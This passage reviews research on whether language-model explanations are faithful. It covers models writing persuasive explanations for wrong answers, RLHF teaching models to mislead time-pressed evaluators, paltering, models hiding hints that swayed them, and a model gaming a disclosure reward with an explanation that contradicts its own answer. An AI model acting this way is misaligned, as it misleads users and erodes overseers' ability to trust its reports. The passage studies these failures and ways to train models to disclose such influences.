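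A user can get a misleading explanation by accident, for example by copying a wrong answer from a worksheet and asking a model why it is right. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make a wrong answer look right. The researchers told models to convince readers that the second-best answer to an ECQA question was definitely correct. Crowdworkers rated how convincing the answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation.

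GPT-4's explanations raised the average rating from 2.96 to 3.53. Claude's raised it only from 3.66 to 3.72, and GPT-3.5's from 3.74 to 3.84. The ratings are noisy. The averages should have been about the same for all three models before anyone read an explanation, but they differed by up to 0.78, which is more than any model's explanations changed them.

The researchers used another model to check the explanations for ten persuasive devices. On the everyday questions, 90% of GPT-4's explanations favoured the wrong answer by comparing it with the alternatives, 79% used selective evidence, and 63% built up a detailed scenario. Appeals to authority were rare. On sentence pairs from SNLI, more than 90% of the explanations reframed the question. In one pair, the premise describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are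 throwing pebbles into water. The right label is entailment, but GPT-4 defended "neutral" by arguing that the hypothesis is accurate but leaves out the clothes and the path. It does leave them out, but a hypothesis doesn't have to be complete to follow from a premise, so the argument works only if the reader accepts a new meaning of "neutral".

The models did some of this because the prompt for the everyday questions told them not to admit that other options were possible. Ajwani and colleagues also expect the same devices in explanations of right answers, so spotting one would not show that an answer is wrong.

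Arguments can influence people even on common-sense questions that they can answer without help. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue for and against right and wrong answers, and people rated each answer's plausibility from 1 to 5. Arguments for wrong answers raised those answers' ratings by almost half a point, and arguments against right answers lowered theirs by more than a point. In one argument against a right answer, GPT-4o claimed that a bedroom is a poor place to listen to the radio in private because many people share theirs.

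Arguments for right answers also lowered the ratings of those answers, by 0.26 points on one dataset and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that people start to doubt something obvious when they read an argument that it is "plausible". However, the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may have contributed to the drop.

Ajwani and colleagues recommend asking a model to argue for several answers. Hearing both sides seemed to help people with the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study. But in Palta and colleagues' study, where people needed no help, hearing both sides narrowed the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers, from 1.76 points to 0.97 on one dataset and from 1.94 to 1.46 on the other.

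In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) varied the style of the explanations. Every answer came with an explanation, and 205 participants rated their trust in right and wrong answers on a seven-point scale. When people said they had relied on the explanation, trust averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, it averaged 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

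The first pair of figures is less alarming than it looks, because people who recognised a wrong answer would probably have said they relied on their own knowledge. The remaining cases are mostly ones where they couldn't tell. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show that explanations raised trust. It is more informative about style. Explanations with citations or statistics in a neutral tone were among the most persuasive, while flattery and emotional language were generally less so. A sober, expert tone is therefore not a reliable sign that an explanation is honest.

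### Does training on approval make models misleading?

A model can learn to give misleading explanations without being asked to, if training rewards them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. If people overlook mistakes, the model can improve its score by making wrong answers look right.

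Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with small models on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first, the model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer while able to consult the story. In the second, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The programming reward came from two simple automatic tests that stood in for human checks.

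| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general preferences. Before training, a model might switch from defending one answer to defending the other, and evaluators noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Models trained on actual correctness misled evaluators far less often.

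The experiment had serious flaws, as Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) show in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the software cut the stories to about a tenth of their average length, and GPT-4o classified some 86–88% of the questions as impossible to answer from the shortened text. The model that supplied the reward was not given the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

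They then repeated the training with the full stories, a newer model and reasoning before the answer, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. This shows that training on preferences can make answers more accurate, but they tested only one of the three settings. They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so they did not show whether the remaining wrong answers became more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic in a reply printed in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They note that training software often cuts long texts short, and that people with little time can't check long documents either. Even so, their results support a narrower claim than their paper makes, that training on approval favours persuasion when the model cannot find the right answer and the judge cannot check it.

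Other evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond that experiment. Zhu and colleagues found that after one model was trained on people's preferences, AI raters caught fewer of its hard-to-judge wrong answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made evaluators more satisfied but also increased four kinds of misleading language. On its Marketplace benchmark, the largest increase was in paltering (misleading people with true statements), which rose by 57.8%. On two other benchmarks, paltering rose by only 7.9% and 4.1%. Checking each statement in such an explanation would not expose the problem, because the model misleads by leaving things out.

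## Can models be trained to explain themselves more faithfully?

Training a model to win people's approval can make its explanations more misleading. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes that reinforcement learning can increase a model's use of hints more than its disclosure of them. Researchers have therefore tried four main ways to improve faithfulness directly. The table shows how each would apply to a bank's model that refuses loans because of applicants' postcodes.

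| Approach | What happens if it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Make the answer depend on the explanation | The model refuses the loan because of the reasons it wrote | The postcode may have determined which reasons it wrote |
| Remove the hidden influence | The model makes the same decision whatever the postcode | Other influences stay hidden |
| Reward disclosure | The model still uses the postcode, but admits it | The model may disclose only the kinds of influence it met in training |
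| Put measurements into words | A separate method measures the postcode's effect, and a language model reports it | The measurement may be wrong, or the wording may distort it |

### Making the answer depend on the explanation

Even in an explain-then-predict model, the answer may depend only on the form of the explanation. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) tried to make the content affect the answer with a method called FRODO. One small model writes the reasoning, and a second reads both the question and the reasoning, then gives the answer.

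The second model sees each training question $x$ with two pieces of reasoning. One, $r_w$, leads to the right answer $y_w$, and the other, $r_l$, has been altered so that it leads to a wrong answer $y_l$. The model has to follow the reasoning both times, so its loss includes the terms

$$-\log P(y_w \mid x, r_w) \quad\text{and}\quad -\log P(y_l \mid x, r_l).$$

A model that looked only at the question would give the same answer twice and get one of them wrong.

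The researchers test whether a model depends on its reasoning by swapping in different reasoning. For example, a model might answer "no" when asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, reasoning that one rules the sea and the other fire. If the researchers substitute reasoning about Neptune, who also rules the sea, a model that depends on its reasoning should switch to "yes". On StrategyQA, such swaps lowered accuracy by 39.9 points with FRODO and by 32.2 points with ordinary training on written reasoning. On a second dataset, the two methods differed by only two points.

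GPT-4 scored low on this measure in school mathematics partly because it identified the swapped steps as wrong and continued with correct ones. Users would want that, so a bigger drop is not always better. Paul and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure doesn't evaluate the model's real internal reasoning.

A worse problem for a loan applicant is that the first model could write "the income is too low" because of the postcode, and the second could refuse the loan because of that sentence. Changing the sentence would change the decision, so the system would pass the test even though the explanation left out the postcode's role.

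### Removing the hidden influence

If a model is trained to ignore a feature such as the postcode, its explanations can omit that feature without being misleading. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) took this approach with GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. In one of their examples, the model's explanation is that oil spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt favours the opposite answer, the explanation changes to say that oil breaks down and adds nutrients.

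The method first has the model answer a question normally. It then adds a hint pointing to a random option and trains the model to produce its original reasoning. Because the hint is sometimes correct, the model learns to ignore hints rather than avoid the options they suggest. The training doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Before training, a user's suggestion made GPT-3.5 choose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often. After training, the effect was 3 points on tasks that were not in the training data. The method also reduced the average effect of eight other kinds of influence from 43 to 27 points, although the model had trained only on users' suggestions. Extra training on the model's own ordinary answers reduced that average only to 38. The method reduced the effect of a wrongly solved example in the prompt from 36 to 10 points, but it reduced the effect of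 a bad argument only from 67 to 59, and the order of the options mattered almost as much as before.

After training, GPT-3.5's explanations were more faithful only because biases influenced its answers less often. It did not mention the remaining influences more often. Chua and colleagues read 1,040 answers that matched a hint or other bias, and for most kinds of bias, no model ever mentioned the influence. GPT-3.5 mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of such cases before training and in none afterwards.

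This method suits a bank that should not be using postcodes at all, but it does not help with income, which the bank may legitimately use and ought to disclose. The method also needs a version of the input without the influence, which is impossible when the influence is the order of the options, because a list always has some order.

### Rewarding disclosure

Cheah and colleagues leave the influence in place and train the model to name it. They illustrate their method with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, the model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit". Training then works as follows:

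1. A program inserts a word, so that Jordan "secretly stayed late".
2. The model answers the new question. Suppose it now chooses "to take credit".
3. The model receives the new question with its new answer and writes 16 explanations.
4. A program checks each explanation for the inserted word. Because the word changed the answer, explanations that mention it earn 1 and the others earn 0. If the word had not changed the answer, the rewards would be reversed.
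5. Training makes the explanations that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The reward would go to an explanation that secrecy suggests Jordan had something to hide, not to one that still described Jordan as a generous colleague.

The training data has to contain equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions. Let $p$ be the share of insertions that change the answer, and suppose a model mentions the inserted word at a fixed rate $m$, whether or not it mattered. Its average reward is

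$$pm + (1-p)(1-m).$$

If only 1.4% of the insertions changed the answer, a model that never mentioned them would earn 0.986. When $p$ is one half, the average is one half for every value of $m$, so the model earns the same whether it mentions the insertions always, never or at random. It can then do better only if its mentions correlate with whether the insertions changed the answer.

Cheah and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, on e-SNLI and Social IQA, a set of questions about people's behaviour. They also tested the models on two tasks not used in training, ComVE and StrategyQA. They inserted random words or opinions such as "My colleague said the answer is C", and the opinions always favoured a wrong answer. The scores are Phi-CCT, the correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation. The paper doesn't report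 separate scores for e-SNLI and Social IQA.

| Model, insertion and tasks tested | Before training | Trained on random words | Trained on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words, familiar tasks | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.178 |
| Llama, random words, new tasks | −0.073 | 0.070 | 0.108 |
| Llama, opinions, familiar tasks | 0.038 | 0.057 | 0.664 |
| Llama, opinions, new tasks | 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.246 |
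| Qwen, random words, familiar tasks | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.208 |
| Qwen, random words, new tasks | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| Qwen, opinions, familiar tasks | 0.058 | 0.069 | 0.607 |
| Qwen, opinions, new tasks | 0.048 | 0.138 | 0.691 |

Both models learned to disclose the kind of influence they were trained on. Disclosure of opinions carried over to new tasks very well in Qwen and partly in Llama, but disclosure of random words hardly carried over.

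Training on one kind of influence transferred only weakly to the other. The clearest transfer was Llama's score of 0.178 on random words after training on opinions. The paper's text mistakenly describes this as transfer from random words to opinions, and suggests that random words teach a more abstract rule because they are harder. But in the table, Llama scores only 0.057 in that direction, barely above where it started, so the suggestion has no support.

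### Detecting an influence without disclosing it

Cheah and colleagues also trained separate copies of the models to answer only "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. On familiar tasks, the correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for random words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. On new tasks, the correlation stayed below 0.14 for both kinds of insertion.

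(The text credits this training with 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen on opinions, but in the tables those scores belong to the reward-based training. The table gives Llama 0.271 for detecting opinions. Two of Llama's rows seem to have changed places, however, so Qwen's results are the safer guide.)

Models that had learned to detect influences still failed to mention them when asked to explain a decision, and often wrote that the word hadn't affected it. So a lack of self-knowledge can't be the only reason for omissions. But the yes-or-no training was narrow and may have taught the models to answer one question without giving them knowledge they could use elsewhere.

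### Old labels, small models and short explanations

Before training, the researchers labeled which insertions influenced the model's answers, and they did not update these labels. Training might change the model so that "secretly" no longer affects its answer, but the explanation would still have to mention the word to earn the reward. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they use the original's, they partly measure how well the trained model explains the original model's decisions.

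Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, suggest that a model trained on old labels can still learn to explain its new behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to state how its answer would change without a hint, using labels based on its behaviour before training. They penalised the model for changing its behaviour, but it still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time, compared with 82% for moral judgements of stories from Reddit and 63% for refusals of requests. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far their models' behaviour drifted, so it is unclear which of these results applies to their models.

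Their training also made explanations shorter, especially when the model judged that the insertion hadn't mattered. A short explanation is less likely to mention an irrelevant word by chance, but it gives the reader less to examine.

The approach also works on models much larger than 8 billion parameters. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trained models of up to 235 billion parameters to write reasoning traces that let another model predict their answers to a changed question. When the original question contains a hint, the changed question is the same one with the hint removed. Hase and Potts repeated the measurements before each round of training, which kept the labels more up to date.

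After training, the other model could identify 87% of hint-influenced answers on SNLI sentence pairs from gpt-oss-120b's traces, up from 12%, with false alarms in under 3% of the remaining cases. In one example, a woman asks whether it was unacceptable to eat the donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its trace mentioned her opinion but not its effect on the answer. After training, the model still answered "no", but its trace disclosed the flattery. It reasoned that eating the donut was unacceptable, then wrote that it would adjust its response to her view.

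Reinforcement learning alone was slow to teach the model to disclose a hint's influence. Having the model rewrite its unfaithful traces to mention the influence, then training it on the rewritten versions, was about five times faster. Rewriting also worked better on new kinds of hint and kept the traces at about their original length, while reinforcement learning made them a third longer. So training for disclosure doesn't always shorten explanations.

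The method has clear gaps. Hase and Potts score disclosure from 0 to 100, with a model that always or never admits influence scoring 0. Their largest model's score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. When they used a variety of related questions instead of hints, explanations became only slightly more informative on two datasets. On two others the improvement came from more consistent answers, and on general exam questions there was no improvement. Training on hints did not help with the related questions.

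### Putting measurements into words

Researchers can measure what affected a model's decision and use a language model to describe the result, rather than rely on the model's own report. The simplest version starts with a highlight, made for example by deleting each word in turn and recording how much the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) presents two methods that turn such measurements into sentences. Scores for single words are often not enough, so some methods score pairs of words. In one fact-checking example, the model's decision depends on the name "Rodney" appearing in both the claim and the evidence.

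Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a language model describing correct measurements may still leave out causes, invent them or read too much into the numbers. For example, if a measurement shows that an applicant's postcode lowered their score, the model might write that people in the area often default, which nobody measured. The researchers recommend restricting the format of the text and checking it against the measurements.

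In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to answer ordinary questions about another model's internal activity. In one test, the other model had learned to give clues to the word "tree" without ever using it, and the explainer model revealed both the word and the clue-giving game. Researchers don't usually count this as introspection, because the explainer is a separate model (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). A model that explains itself has the practical advantage that any user can question it in an ordinary chat.

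*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained explainer models on the results of three kinds of measurement: which inputs activate an internal pattern, what happens when part of the internal activity is replaced, and what happens when part of the input is removed. For the second, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" while inserting activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed to Italy. The table shows how often the explainer described the effect on Qwen3-8B exactly.

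| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |

Training greatly improved the explanations, and Qwen learned to explain itself better than Llama learned to explain Qwen. Li and colleagues conclude that a model has privileged access to its own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that this advantage follows from the architecture, because another model must first learn to translate the internal activity, while a model explaining itself already uses the same format. One of Li and colleagues' results supports this objection. When the researchers trained the translation in advance, a larger Llama model described a smaller one's internal activity much better, though still not as well as the smaller model did.

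The objection applies less directly to hints, since that task involves only text. But in that task, Qwen could work out how it would answer without the hint, which is easier for Qwen than for Llama. A loan applicant may not care whether this counts as introspection, as long as the report is right. Li and colleagues advise checking such reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

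### When the measure becomes the reward

After a model has been trained to score well on a faithfulness test, a high score is weaker evidence that its explanations are faithful, because the model may have learned another way to score well. For example, it could copy large parts of the question into its explanation to be sure of including the word the test requires. Cheah and colleagues checked for this kind of copying and found no sign of it.

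Their examples also show a different failure, in which an explanation earns the full reward even though it contradicts the model's answer. In one question, Remy is in a hurry to give directions and cuts to the chase, and one option is to give them "in an tutorially organized fashion". Inserting "tutorially" changed a model's answer to making sure the directions were accurate. After training, the model explained that Remy would not worry about making the directions accurate "or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation earned the full reward because it contains the inserted word.

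The good results on opinions might also come from a simple rule, "mention the colleague if we agree". The inserted opinion always favours a wrong answer, so when the model's answer matches the colleague's, the opinion has usually changed the model's answer. A model could therefore earn most of the reward by following this rule, without knowing what caused its decision. That would help explain why disclosure of opinions carried over to new tasks and disclosure of random words did not.

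Researchers could find out by having the colleague suggest the answer that the model would have given anyway. A model that can detect what influenced its answer would not mention the colleague, while one following the rule would still credit the colleague. Hase and Potts guard against a related problem by checking how well an observer predicts from the model's answer alone. If adding the reasoning trace doesn't improve those predictions, a high score can't be attributed to the explanation.

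In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of check inside the network. They trained models to report how active a particular neuron was while the model read a text, and the reports were accurate. But when they replaced the neuron's activity with a different value, the reports often didn't change to match, especially in the later layers. The models had learned to guess the value from other signals, much as someone might guess a thermometer's reading from the season.

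Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training, so that guessing no longer worked. This fixed most of the problem and also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The fix did not carry over to neurons or layers missing from the training. Once researchers build a check into training, it can no longer serve as an independent test, so they need to keep some kinds of influence out of training and test the model on those.
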